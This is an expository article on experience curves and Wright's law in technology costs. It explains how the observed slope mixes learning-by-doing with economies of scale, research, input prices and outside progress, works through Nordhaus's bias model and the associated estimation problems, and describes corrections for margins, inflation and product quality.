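# Separating learning from other causes of falling technology costs

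## What an experience curve shows and which causes it combines

An experience curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to cumulative output, the total number of units made so far. For many manufactured goods, from aircraft to solar panels, unit cost falls by about the same percentage every time cumulative output doubles. Planners use this regularity to forecast costs, and governments use it to justify subsidies, on the reasoning that buying more of an expensive technology now will make it cheaper later. The subsidy argument works only if the added output causes the fall in cost. Larger factories, research, cheaper materials and inventions from other industries also lower costs, often while output is growing.

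### From aircraft factories to whole industries

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of an airplane's cost against its number in the production sequence. *Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina, 1999) recounts that the graphs curved downward on ordinary axes and looked straight on logarithmic ones. The data were thin, with one series ending before the 150th airplane and another before the 40th. Later writers remember the 20% fall in labour hours per airplane with each doubling of the total built.

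Wright may not have cared much whether the horizontal axis showed cumulative output or the rate of output. Mishina points out that output per month was hard to measure at all, because airplanes took so long to build and customers wanted so few. In his 1936 paper, Wright attributed the effect to workers' growing proficiency, but also to spreading set-up time over more airplanes and to tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Mishina notes that this closely matches Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, which Smith meant as an account of large-scale production. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright's paper and finds that only one is clearly a form of learning. The other two fit economies of scale just as well.

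Researchers later found similar curves in shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, named the pattern the "experience curve" and made much bolder claims for it, saying that all costs fell by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output, without limit. Wright studied the labour and materials in particular airplanes, whereas a modern curve for solar panels plots an average world price against the cumulative output of all manufacturers. *The experience curve theory and its application* (Samadi 2018), a review of work on power plants, cites the energy researcher Gregory Nemet's point that using industry-wide data in this way assumes every company benefits from the experience of all the others. Wright's data can't test this strong assumption because they covered individual aircraft programmes.

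### The power law

"Experience curve" and "Wright's law" are often interchangeable in practice, but it helps to keep them apart. McNerney and colleagues (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, use the first for the plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and the second for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law:

c = c0 · Y^(−b)

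Here c is unit cost, Y is cumulative output, c0 is the cost of the first unit and b is the learning coefficient. Doubling Y multiplies cost by 2^(−b), however large Y already is. The percentage fall per doubling, the learning rate, follows directly, and so does the reverse conversion:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

b = −ln(1 − learning rate) / ln 2

With b = 0.32, 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, so the learning rate is about 20%. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, would reduce cost to 11% of its starting level. Some fields instead report the fraction of cost that remains after each doubling. Energy economists call this fraction the progress ratio, 0.8 in this case, and the US Government Accountability Office, in *Unit Formulation*, calls it an 80 percent slope.

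Accounts also differ on which cost Wright meant. Mishina describes it as the cost of the Nth airplane, while *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis, describes it as the average labour cost of all airplanes up to that point. Once Y is large, the average under a power law is the cost of the latest unit divided by (1 − b). Both curves therefore have the same exponent, but at b = 0.32 the average is about 47% above the cost of the latest unit, so the distinction matters when reading a price off the curve.

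*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) reports that the vast majority of learning rates in an older survey lie between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to a b between about 0.07 and 0.7. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have a b near zero. How well the line fits the data also varies. In Samadi's plots, world solar module prices from 1975 to 2015 give a learning rate of 22%, and the line accounts for 93% of the variation in log prices. US wind project costs from 1983 to 2015 give a learning rate of 6%, and the line accounts for only a third of the variation in log costs.

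Wright's law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and researchers usually estimate it by regressing the logarithm of cost on the logarithm of cumulative output. The exponent from this regression is the observed slope, β. A good fit is only weak evidence that β equals b, the effect of experience itself. Suppose cost falls 7% a year for reasons unrelated to the product's own output, while cumulative output grows 25% a year. Cumulative output then doubles every 3.1 years and cost falls by 20% in that time, so the plot is a perfectly straight experience curve with a "learning rate" of 20%. McNerney and colleagues note that a power law in cumulative output and an exponential fall over time can both hold whenever cumulative output grows exponentially.

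### The causes behind the slope

Learning-by-doing is improvement that comes from repeating production. Workers get faster at their tasks, and managers find better ways to divide the work and reduce waste. Samadi distinguishes it from learning-by-using, in which customers learn to install and operate the product, and learning-by-interacting, in which they report problems back to the maker. The curve uses cumulative output as a proxy for all three, so it cannot separate them. The choice of cost measure also affects which learning the curve includes. For example, what operators learn about running a wind farm affects the cost of its electricity but not the price of the turbine.

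Economies of scale come from a higher rate of output or a larger plant. They depend on how much a producer makes now, Q, whereas learning depends on how much it has made in total, Y. If a factory doubles its monthly output for a year and then drops back, it loses the scale savings but may keep much of what its people learned. In most data the two effects are hard to tell apart, because Y is the sum of past Q and the two quantities tend to rise together.

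The prices of inputs (materials, energy, labour and capital) can move a curve in either direction. Studies of wind power that use global deployment and older data typically find learning rates of 10–19%, while three studies with data running to 2008, 2012 and 2014 find only 2–8%. One of several possible reasons Samadi gives is that steel and copper, both major turbine inputs, were especially expensive between 2005 and 2008. In a regression on cumulative output alone, the higher prices would appear as slower learning.

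Research lowers costs in proportion to the effort put into it, regardless of how much is being produced. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, explain that a curve with output as its only variable attributes all the gains from research to learning-by-doing. Research and learning-by-doing also reinforce each other. A firm that expects high sales has more reason to pay for research into its production process, so a growing market can lower costs through research as well as through production experience.

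Regulation usually adds costs, because a stricter safety or emissions rule requires more equipment, inspection or construction time. Ouassou and colleagues describe a study of hydrogen plants, with cost data going back to the 1940s, in which stricter environmental rules were among the factors that lowered the learning rate. In that case, the observed slope understates what producers learned.

Progress can also come from other industries. Ouassou and colleagues attribute much of the historical improvement in solar panels to the semiconductor industry. A maker of fuel cell cars gets cheaper batteries and electric drive trains because other companies build battery cars. Experience may well have produced these gains, but it was experience with other products, which the cumulative output of solar panels or fuel cell cars does not measure.

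Omitting any of these causes from the regression biases β if the omitted cause is correlated with cumulative output (omitted-variable bias). Samadi expects this bias to exaggerate learning in most cases, since most of the omitted causes lower costs over time. Regulation and expensive steel are exceptions because they raise costs.

For most purposes what matters about each cause is whether more demand for the technology would change it.

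| Cause | What it follows | Would extra demand for the technology change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning-by-doing | Cumulative output | Yes, and much of the gain may last |
| Economies of scale | Current output, plant size | Yes, while output stays high |
| Research that sales pay for | Current and expected sales | Yes, with a delay |
| Research on public budgets | Government decisions | Mostly not |
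| Input prices | Commodity, labour and capital markets | Seldom, though a big buyer can push them up |
| Regulation | Law and politics | Seldom directly |
| Progress from other industries | Those industries' output and research | No |

The causes fall into three groups. The first is learning-by-doing itself. The second is the other effects of growing demand, which are economies of scale and research funded by sales. Together, these two groups make up demand-driven progress. The third group contains all causes from outside the technology's own market.

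These categories overlap somewhat. An accident at one plant can lead to rules for all plants, so some regulation results from deployment. The grouping also depends on the unit of study, because a rival's experience is an external cause for a single factory but an internal one for the industry as a whole.

### What "exogenous" means

Economists call a cause exogenous when it comes from outside the system they are studying, so the word's meaning depends on the system. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), the economist William Nordhaus first uses it in the broad sense common in economic models, for technology that advances at a pace determined by science and unaffected by prices, taxes and regulation. In his model, however, it covers every source of progress except learning, including research and economies of scale. If a subsidy raises a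 factory's sales and the factory grows, the cost savings from its larger scale would be endogenous in the first sense and exogenous in the model.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) separate exogenous from endogenous causes differently in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, a study of US military production in the Second World War. They treat a time trend unrelated to a product's own experience as exogenous, and count research that grows along with experience as endogenous, together with learning. In the energy system models that Ouassou and colleagues review, "exogenous" mainly describes how the software handles costs. Learning is exogenous if the modeller supplies future costs as a function of time alone. One awkward result is that the model may delay investment in a technology for a decade until it gets cheap, even though nobody is buying it in the meantime. Dutton and Thomas,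 in a 1984 review of more than 200 studies, classify the causes of firms' progress as exogenous or endogenous, and also as autonomous or induced.

Two studies of the same industry can therefore report different "exogenous" shares simply because they define the term differently. A study that counts scale and research as exogenous will find a larger share than one that counts them as effects of demand. The narrow definition is the most useful for policy. It defines exogenous progress, h, as the yearly fall in cost that would have happened regardless of how much of the technology was produced.

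### Three questions that need different amounts of separation

Forecasting cost on the present path requires little knowledge of what is causing it to fall. In the earlier example, cumulative output grows 25% a year and cost falls 7% a year. If both trends continue, cost will be about 20% lower in three years, whether or not learning is responsible. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested forecasts on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found that a simple time trend does just as well as Wright's law for business-as-usual forecasts and is more convenient. They use the term "Wright's law" to avoid taking a position on the cause.

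Learning and exogenous progress imply different future costs when output growth changes. If growth in cumulative output slows to 10% a year, a pure learning effect with b = 0.32 lowers cost by only 3% a year, while pure exogenous progress still lowers it by 7%. Likewise, Ouassou and colleagues consider it mostly a philosophical issue that the effect of research is attributed to output, as long as research budgets and output rise together. If they stop rising together, the forecaster needs to know which one lowered costs.

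Estimating what an added unit of demand would do requires first separating learning from the other causes of falling costs. Suppose a subsidy doubles cumulative output by some date, compared with no subsidy. If experience accounts for the whole slope, cost at that date is 20% lower than it would have been. If experience accounts for half of it (b = 0.16), cost is about 10% lower, and if the slope is entirely exogenous, the subsidy does not reduce cost. All three cases produce the same historical plot. Falling prices also raise sales, and therefore cumulative output, and Nordhaus shows that this reverse causality too pushes the observed slope away from b.

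An analyst evaluating a subsidy mostly doesn't need to separate the ways that demand lowers costs. Extra demand leads to learning, larger plants and sales-funded research together, and the buyer benefits from all of them. The distinction does matter for a temporary programme, because savings from a high rate of output disappear when the rate falls.

Explaining what caused a past decline is the most demanding of the three tasks. A ministry choosing between research grants, support for larger factories and purchase subsidies needs to know how much of the decline came from research, scale and demand separately, as does anyone who hopes to repeat the success of solar panels with another technology. Even these categories are too broad for the task. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik break down the cost of solar panels into engineering variables, and they treat changes in those variables separately from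 research, learning-by-doing and scale economies, which they call "high-level mechanisms". The high-level causes also overlap. If growing sales lead a company to build a larger plant around a machine that its laboratory developed, there is no single correct way to divide the saving between scale, research and demand.

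## Why past data rarely separate learning from other progress

Nordhaus set out the problem algebraically in a 2009 working paper and published a revised version in *The Energy Journal* in 2014. Energy and climate modellers had begun to use the slope of a historical cost curve as the learning coefficient. Nordhaus thought this dangerous, because a model with inflated learning coefficients will favour the wrong technologies. His model uses only two relationships, one for cost and one for demand, to show how the observed slope combines the effects of learning with those of every other kind of progress.

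### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus assumes that output grows at a constant rate g and always has. Adding up all past output then gives a simple result:

Y = Q / g

An industry that has always grown 10% a year has produced ten times its current annual output in total. Cumulative output Y is a fixed multiple of annual output Q, so both grow at the same rate g.

Cost falls for two reasons. Experience lowers it with the exponent b, and everything else together lowers it at a steady yearly rate h:

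c = c0 · e^(−h·t) · Y^(−b)

Here t is time in years. The yearly rate at which cost falls, p, is then

p = h + b·g

These rates are logarithmic, so a g of 0.30 means that output grows about 35% a year. For small rates the distinction hardly matters.

Nordhaus uses the same p for the fall in price. He assumes that price stays proportional to the current cost of making one more unit, and in the 2014 article Nordhaus adds explicitly that this cost does not depend on how much the industry makes that year. Price therefore falls exactly as fast as cost. Buyers respond with elasticity ε, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. Sales also grow at a rate z for reasons other than price, such as rising population and income:

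g = ε·p + z

Cost now depends on growth and growth depends on cost. Solving the two equations together gives

p = (h + b·z) / (1 − ε·b)

g = (ε·h + z) / (1 − ε·b)

The denominator comes from a feedback loop. A lower cost raises sales, the extra sales add experience, and the experience lowers cost again. Each round is ε·b times the size of the one before. The rounds shrink and add up to a finite total only if ε·b is below 1; otherwise the industry has no steady growth rate.

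The observed slope is the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative output, and the denominators cancel:

β = p / g = (h + b·z) / (ε·h + z)

Nordhaus remarks on how hard it would be to get b out of this expression. He writes that an analyst would need reliable estimates of h, ε and z. But dividing p = h + b·g by g gives the same slope in a shorter form:

β = b + h/g

The elasticity and growth of demand affect the slope only through g, the growth rate of output, which anyone with output data can measure. The bias is h/g, where h, the yearly rate of non-learning progress, is the only missing number. A plot of cost against cumulative output does not show how large the bias is.

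### How large the bias can be

Nordhaus gives the example of an industry where the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, demand grows 4% a year for reasons other than price (z = 0.04), and progress unrelated to experience cuts cost by 1% a year (h = 0.01). If there is no learning (b = 0), cost falls 1% a year, output grows 5% a year, and the slope of the experience curve is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. An analyst would report a learning rate of 13%, even though experience had no effect on cost.

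With b = 0.25 and the other parameters unchanged, output growth rises to 6.7% a year, cost falls 2.7% a year, and the slope is 0.4. The true learning rate is 16%, but the curve gives 24%. The bias in the slope falls from 0.2 to 0.15 because learning speeds up growth, so the same h is divided by a larger g.

Even when every parameter is known, the share of this decline due to non-learning progress can defensibly be calculated in two ways. Non-learning progress directly supplies 1 percentage point of the 2.7% annual decline, or 38%. But it also lowers prices, which raises sales and adds experience. If h were zero, cost would fall by only 1.3% a year, so including this indirect effect, non-learning progress is responsible for half the decline.

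Solar panel output has grown faster. Over 41 years of data, Lafond and colleagues measure a slope of 0.38 for photovoltaic modules, with output growing at a logarithmic rate of 0.315 a year. With round numbers close to these, β = 0.35 and g = 0.30, cost falls 10.5% a year. If 5 of those percentage points came from causes other than the industry's own experience, h/g is 0.17, about half the slope, and b is only 0.18. The table gives other combinations that would have produced the same history.

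| Non-learning progress (h), per year | Learning coefficient (b) | Learning rate | Cost decline from experience (b·g), per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.35 | 22% | 10.5% |
| 2.5% | 0.27 | 17% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.18 | 12% | 5.5% |
| 7.5% | 0.10 | 7% | 3% |
| 10.5% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Rapid growth makes the estimate of b less sensitive to errors in h. At g = 0.30, an error of one percentage point in h changes b by 0.03. At g = 0.03, the same error changes b by 0.33, which is more than the learning coefficient of many products.

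The data that Lafond and colleagues collected for 51 technologies fit this pattern. All seven products with slopes above 1 had output growth of about 6% a year or less. Milk is an extreme case. Its output grew 0.8% a year while a performance measure, which stands in for cost, improved by 2% a year. The resulting slope of 2.6 implies that cost falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative output. A doubling would take about ninety years, so it seems more likely that dairy farming improved for reasons unrelated to how much milk farmers had already produced. The slope is so steep partly because of how Lafond and colleagues estimate output before their data begin. They divide the first year's output by the average growth rate, which gives slow-growing products a very large starting value for cumulative output and makes their slopes steeper. They warn that this correction may not be meaningful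 for a given product.

### Which way the bias runs

Subtracting b from the observed slope gives the bias in terms of Nordhaus's own parameters:

β − b = h·(1 − ε·b) / (ε·h + z)

If h is positive, the bias is upward when ε·b is less than 1. Nordhaus's 2009 working paper reverses this inequality, apparently by mistake. It says that for elasticities below about 4 one would expect ε·b to exceed 1, "in which case the bias is upwards", but with b = 0.25, an elasticity below 4 puts ε·b below 1. His summary for a 2010 workshop at the US National Academies repeats the error. His conclusion and both numerical examples are correct.

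The condition that ε·b is below 1 holds in any steadily growing industry, because the formula for g would give a negative growth rate if ε·b were above 1. Within the model, the slope therefore overstates learning in any growing industry where h is positive. It understates learning only if h is negative, for example because stricter regulation or more expensive materials push cost up faster than outside progress pulls it down.

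Economies of scale do not fit neatly into h, where Nordhaus puts them, because h does not depend on sales. Suppose cost falls with current output according to some exponent. Since Y is a fixed multiple of Q, that exponent adds directly to the slope without being divided by g, and the saving looks exactly like learning. Fast growth therefore reduces the bias in an estimate of b from steady outside progress, but not the bias from economies of scale.

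### Omitted causes, reverse causality and collinearity

In their wartime study, Lafond and colleagues separate what writers on experience curves often call a single "identification problem" into three problems: an omitted cause, reverse causality and collinearity. Each can occur without the others and needs a different remedy.

The omitted cause is h. To see its effect alone, suppose that buyers ignore price, so ε = 0 and falling costs do not raise sales. The slope becomes b + h/z. With Nordhaus's numbers and b = 0.25, the slope is 0.5, which is further from the true value of 0.25 than the 0.4 he gets with ε = 1. Price-sensitive demand reduces the bias here because it makes output grow faster. The obvious remedy is to add the missing cause to the regression, usually as a time trend.

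Reverse causality does no harm by itself in Nordhaus's smooth model: if h = 0, the slope equals b whatever the elasticity. It matters when it combines with outside progress, and the extreme case is z = 0, where price cuts are the only reason sales grow. The slope then reduces to

β = 1/ε

The learning coefficient has dropped out. The plot is the industry's demand curve with the axes swapped, although it looks like an experience curve.

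*How useful are learning curves, really?*, from the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives an example in which solar costs fall 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to output, and each 20% price cut doubles demand. The industry starts in 1976 with cumulative output of 0.4 megawatts. In 1978 the price falls by 20%, and over the next two years the industry makes another 0.4 megawatts, bringing the total to 0.8. After the next price cut it makes 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Cost falls 20% with every doubling of cumulative output, even though a subsidy in this industry would have no effect on cost. The elasticity of demand is about 3.1, and its reciprocal, 0.32, is the exponent of a 20% learning rate.

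Real costs also fluctuate irregularly, so reverse causality remains a problem even when the regression includes a time trend. A chance fall in cost raises sales, so low cost and high output occur together for reasons unrelated to learning. If experience moves in step with sales, the regression gives a weighted average of b and 1/ε, with more weight on 1/ε when cost shocks are larger relative to independent shifts in demand. Since 1/ε is greater than b in any steadily growing industry, this also biases the estimate upward.

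Experience responds slowly to sales, but cost shocks often last for years, so their effect on experience through sales has time to build up. Lafond and colleagues summarise a simulation of this problem from the economist Peter Thompson's 2012 paper. Thompson made cost depend only on time and persistent disturbances, with no learning, and assumed that demand was elastic. Regressions of cost on cumulative output still found an effect of experience. The simulation shows that such regressions can find learning where there is none, but not that actual experience curves are false. Thompson concludes that there is not enough direct evidence to move from a cost–quantity relationship to a theory of organisational learning. Researchers can avoid reverse causality by studying changes in demand that falling costs did not cause, such as the military orders that Lafond and colleagues use.

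Adding a time trend to account for the omitted cause usually introduces collinearity, because the trend and cumulative output rise together so closely that a regression can't separate their effects on cost. This doesn't bias the estimate of b, but makes it very imprecise and sensitive to small changes in the data or the equation. Several studies of energy technologies have had this problem. More years of the same steady growth improve the estimate only slowly. The remedy is data from periods of uneven growth, when cumulative output tracks time less closely.

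### Why cumulative output tracks the calendar

In 1979 Devendra Sahal gave a general rule for why output-based and time-based curves coincide. If cost falls exponentially at rate p and cumulative output rises exponentially at rate g, then cost falls as a power law in cumulative output, with exponent p/g. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) use this rule to explain why studies that track progress by calendar time and studies that track it by cumulative output can both fit their data well.

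Lafond and colleagues checked the relationship on their 51 technologies by separately measuring the rate of cost decline, the growth rate of cumulative output, and the slope relating cost to cumulative output. For methanol, cost fell 8.2% a year and cumulative output grew 9.1% a year, so the predicted slope was 0.90, close to the 0.92 from the regression. The match was generally as close for the other technologies.

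Steady growth sounds like a strong assumption, since factories have good and bad years. But the assumption concerns cumulative output, which is much smoother than annual output. At 10% growth, a year's production is about a tenth of everything the industry has ever made. A year in which output is 20% above its trend therefore adds only an extra 2% to the total. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this smoothing. If annual output follows a random walk with average growth g, and its yearly growth has variance σ², then

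variance of yearly growth in Y ≈ σ² · tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly equal to its argument when the argument is small, so at g = 0.10 the variance of growth in cumulative output is about 5% of σ², and the standard deviation is about 22% of σ. Slower growth means more smoothing, because the accumulated stock is larger relative to a year's output. In the wartime study, Air Force procurement grew about 6.8% a month between January 1942 and January 1944, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.87 points for growth in cumulative output, and the measured figure was 0.63.

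This smoothness limits what a regression can find. If an analyst regresses yearly changes in cost on yearly changes in cumulative output and includes a time trend, the standard error of b is roughly

(scatter in yearly cost changes) / (standard deviation of yearly growth in Y × √number of years)

For ethylene, Lafond and colleagues' table gives scatter of 5.7 points and growth that varied by only 0.5 points over twelve yearly changes. The standard error is about 3, for a coefficient that should lie between 0 and 1. Photovoltaics have forty yearly changes and growth that varied by 13 points, which brings the standard error down to about 0.17. A 95% range still extends about 0.34 either side of the estimate, nearly as much as the observed slope of 0.38. Only a few products had growth erratic enough for a tight estimate. Wind turbines had growth that varied by 34 points and a standard error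 of about 0.035, which would rule out a large b but would hardly distinguish their slope of 0.07 from zero. All of these calculations assume that changes in cost did not cause the swings in output, and reverse causality would make the estimates less reliable.

Smooth cumulative output also explains why a time trend matched Wright's law in the forecasting tests. When cumulative output grows at a constant rate, the two methods have the same expected error. Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the actual future path of output, but this improved its forecasts only slightly. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Lafond and colleagues say they tried only to show that the errors were compatible with Wright's law, and did not test whether a spurious experience curve would also produce them.

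Technologies whose effort did not grow exponentially should be more informative. Singh and colleagues cite work by Magee and others, who used patents to measure effort and found that performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the time-based law is more fundamental. The result is evidence against a simple link between patenting and progress, but patents are a poor substitute for cumulative output, which may have kept growing exponentially in the same technologies.

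The length of a cost decline is another clue to its cause. In *Learning by Doing*, Thompson (2010) reviews research on passive learning, meaning learning-by-doing without deliberate investment. He concludes that productivity growth driven mainly by passive learning always reaches a limit, and that sustained growth generally has other sources. Passive learning alone is therefore unlikely to explain a cost curve that stays straight for forty years. The size of b remains uncertain, however, because learning may have contributed a great deal at the beginning and little afterwards.

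### Nordhaus's two tests on American data

Nordhaus ran the regressions on US statistics to see whether the instability he predicted appears in practice. His first test uses multifactor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in the non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007. When input prices are constant, rising productivity means falling unit cost. He measured experience as cumulative output since 1800, using government figures from 1929 onward and assuming 3.9% annual growth before that.

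| Regression | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Time trend only | Productivity grows 1.05% a year |
| Cumulative output only | b = 0.278 (± 0.009), a learning rate of about 18% |
| Both together | b = 2.149 (± 0.27), a learning rate of about 77% |

Time and cumulative output each give a sensible result when used alone. Dividing the time coefficient, 0.0105, by the learning coefficient, 0.278, gives 3.8%, close to the annual growth of cumulative output, as Sahal's relationship predicts. With both variables in the regression, the learning coefficient becomes almost eight times larger. Cumulative output growing at 3.8% a year would then raise productivity by about 8% a year, but actual productivity rose by about 1%. The time trend must therefore be about −7% a year, which would implausibly mean that American businesses were becoming less productive for reasons unrelated to their experience.

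Collinearity alone would give the estimate of 2.149 a wide margin of error. The stated margin is narrow, probably because the errors are not independent. In his 2010 summary, Nordhaus reports a serial correlation of 0.89 for the errors in the simplest learning regression, so a year above the fitted line is usually followed by another. Sixty years of data then contain about as much information as a handful of independent observations, and the stated margin is far too small. With a trend in the regression, the estimate of b depends only on small departures of cumulative output from steady growth. Anything else that changed productivity growth during those decades, such as the slowdown that began in the 1970s, can distort the estimate.

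When Lafond and colleagues regressed the level of cost on the level of cumulative output for 51 technologies, the errors in about half of the regressions were so persistent that two unrelated but trending series could have given an equally good fit. That is one reason they prefer to use yearly changes.

The second test covers 34 major industry groups, including farms, chemicals, computers and retail trade, from 1947 or 1959 to 2007. Nordhaus had no direct cost data for them, so he compared each industry's product price with average hourly earnings, which he took to approximate what production would have cost if technology had not changed. If wages rise 5% and the industry's price rises 2%, he counts a 3% fall in real cost. He estimated experience before the data begin by dividing first-year output by its growth rate over the first seven years.

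Without a time trend, the learning coefficients ranged from −0.15 to 10.1, with a mean of 2.10 and a median of 1.16. The median corresponds to a learning rate of 55%. Only four of the 34 industries had coefficients between 0 and 0.5, which Nordhaus regards as the plausible range. When he added a time trend, the new estimates had a correlation of only 0.009 with the first set. Correcting for serial correlation changed the estimates again. He concludes that estimates of learning depend heavily on the form of the equation, and that the high mean and median suggest an upward bias.

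### What the industry test can show

The instability is the more convincing of these results, although the correlation of 0.009 exaggerates it. Four of the estimates with a time trend were above 20 or below −20, outside the range of Nordhaus's plot, and a few extreme values can dominate a correlation even if the remaining industries agree fairly well. The 34 industries also overlap. The working paper lists 36, and some of them contain others. For example, the list includes air, rail and truck transportation as well as transportation and warehousing as a whole.

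The high median is weaker evidence of the bias Nordhaus describes, because his measure of cost would raise it even without that bias. Wages are only part of an industry's costs. If labour is a third of those costs, and the prices of everything else the industry buys rise 2 percentage points a year more slowly than wages, its product price will rise 1.3 points more slowly than wages even if its own methods never improve. At 3% output growth this adds 0.44 to the slope, nearly the full width of the plausible range. Part of this is non-learning progress in his wide sense, such as better and cheaper materials from suppliers, and part is only labour becoming more expensive relative to capital. Changes in profit margins would also affect the measure, since he observes prices and assumes that they follow cost.

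Nordhaus anticipates the objection that whole industries are too broad for a learning curve. He replies that the official price and output indexes are unusually careful, and he works out when the learning curves of individual processes can be combined into a single curve for the industry. The industry's learning coefficient is the average of the process coefficients, weighted by each process's share of output value, provided there is little error from uneven growth, faulty productivity measures, or any correlation between a process's learning rate and its growth rate.

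His own model gives a reason to doubt the last of these conditions. When demand responds to price, processes with a larger b grow faster because their prices fall faster. The industry's cost then falls faster than its average learning coefficient predicts, so the aggregate slope is too steep even if every process follows a perfect learning curve with h = 0. This bias is distinct from the one in β = b + h/g, but the industry test cannot separate the two.

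Much of this does not apply to a narrow product with factory cost records, because its maker can measure actual costs and there is less variety to average over. Such a product may also grow faster than a mature industry. In an economy growing 3–4% a year, each percentage point of non-learning progress adds about 0.3 to the slope, roughly ten times what it adds for a product growing at 30%. The median of 1.16 is therefore a poor guide to how far the curve for solar panels or batteries overstates learning.

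## Correcting the data for margins, quality and input prices

Most experience curves plot market prices because few companies publish what their products cost to make. A market price also reflects profit margins, inflation, changes in the product and the cost of materials, and any of these can move the observed slope β by as much as learning does. Analysts can remove much of their effect with company accounts, price indexes and records of materials use before trying to estimate b.

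### From price to cost

A company's gross margin is the share of its sales revenue that remains after it has paid the direct costs of making its products. Unit cost is therefore

c = price × (1 − gross margin)

If the margin is constant, as Nordhaus assumes, price falls at the same rate as cost, so only a changing margin affects the slope. Pillai (2015), in *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics*, calculated unit costs for 15 listed solar panel makers by dividing the cost of goods sold in their annual reports by the watts they shipped. The last column below is the price implied by the average cost and average margin.

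| Year | Gross margin | Unit cost ($ per watt, 2011 dollars) | Implied price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 17% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 2006 | 20% | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 2007 | 21% | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 2008 | 19% | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 2009 | 21% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2010 | 22% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 2011 | 11% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2012 | 2% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The margin fell from 22% in 2010 to 2% in 2012, which would have cut the price by a fifth even if cost had stayed the same (0.78/0.98 = 0.80). Cost also halved in those two years, so the price fell by about 60%. On a logarithmic scale, the margin accounts for about a quarter of that fall.

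A given fall in margins distorts the estimated learning rate less when the data cover more doublings of cumulative production. Suppose cost falls 20% per doubling and the ratio of price to cost falls 20% in total over the period. If the data cover one doubling, price falls 36%, so the learning rate appears to be 36% instead of 20%. If they cover ten doublings, it appears to be about 22%.

Margins as low as those of 2012 do not last. Pillai's cost figures include materials, direct labour, utilities and depreciation but leave out research, marketing and administration, so a company with a 2% gross margin loses money once it has paid for those. *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*, an earlier version of a paper by Reichelstein and Sahoo (2016), cites industry analysts who thought the steep price declines might largely reflect excessive factory building. In 2024, factory capacity again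 far exceeded demand, and several of the largest Chinese makers sold at a loss. Prices from such years make the learning curve too steep. When margins recover, prices can rise without any loss of manufacturing knowledge.

Early in a product's life, the first makers may keep prices high while their costs fall, until competitors arrive and push prices down toward cost. The Boston Consulting Group called this a price umbrella. A curve fitted to prices then understates the fall in costs at first and overstates it afterwards.

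Company accounts cover only part of the industry. Pillai's firms made only 13% of the world's panels in 2005 and 38% in 2012. Before then, oil companies and Japanese conglomerates dominated the industry, and they did not report the costs of their solar divisions separately. Margins also don't explain some price changes. Panel prices rose in 2007 with almost no change in the margin, because the panel makers' own costs had gone up.

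### Inflation

If general prices rise at a yearly rate π and the analyst does not adjust for inflation, the observed slope is too small by π/g, where g is the yearly growth rate of output. With 3% inflation, the error is 0.10 for a product whose output grows at a rate of 0.30. At a growth rate of 0.05, the error is 0.6, which is enough to hide almost any learning effect.

The inflation adjustment should use one general price index for all cost components. In their history of coal-fired electricity, McNerney and colleagues apply the GDP deflator, a price index for the whole economy, to coal, transport, construction and maintenance because this preserves the ratios between their prices. A special index of power plant construction costs would remove part of the change they wanted to explain.

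Published series can also mix dollars of different years. The energy research company BloombergNEF surveys battery prices every year, reports the change after inflation, and restates older prices in current dollars. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gives the 2025 average as $108. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives it as $111. The rise to $117 is 5% from the restated price but 8% from the original one.

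The error grows when an analyst compares headline prices across several years. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) lists prices of $139 for 2023, $115 for 2024 and $108 for 2025. The fall from $139 to the 2026 price of $117 is 16%, whereas the survey's own yearly changes of −20%, −8% and +5% compound to a fall of about 23%.

### Quality and the choice of unit

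A solar panel's power in watts is its area times the intensity of the standard test light times its efficiency, the share of that light it converts to electricity. The average efficiency of the panels in Pillai's data rose from 12.4% in 2005 to 15.1% in 2012. If the cost per square metre had stayed the same, this alone would have cut the cost per watt by 18%. Buyers want electricity, so cost per watt is a better measure than cost per panel, which would not reflect this improvement.

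The slope of a cost curve also depends on how cumulative output is measured. McNerney and colleagues plot the cost of building coal plants against both the number of generating units built and total capacity. If units get larger over time, capacity doubles more often than the number of units, so the same cost history gives a smaller slope against capacity.

Even cost per kilowatt of capacity can be a misleading measure. A wind turbine with longer blades costs more per kilowatt but captures more energy from the same wind, so the price per kilowatt may rise while the cost of electricity falls. Cost per kilowatt-hour is closer to what the buyer wants, but it also depends on interest rates and how windy the sites are, so the analyst has to hold those constant.

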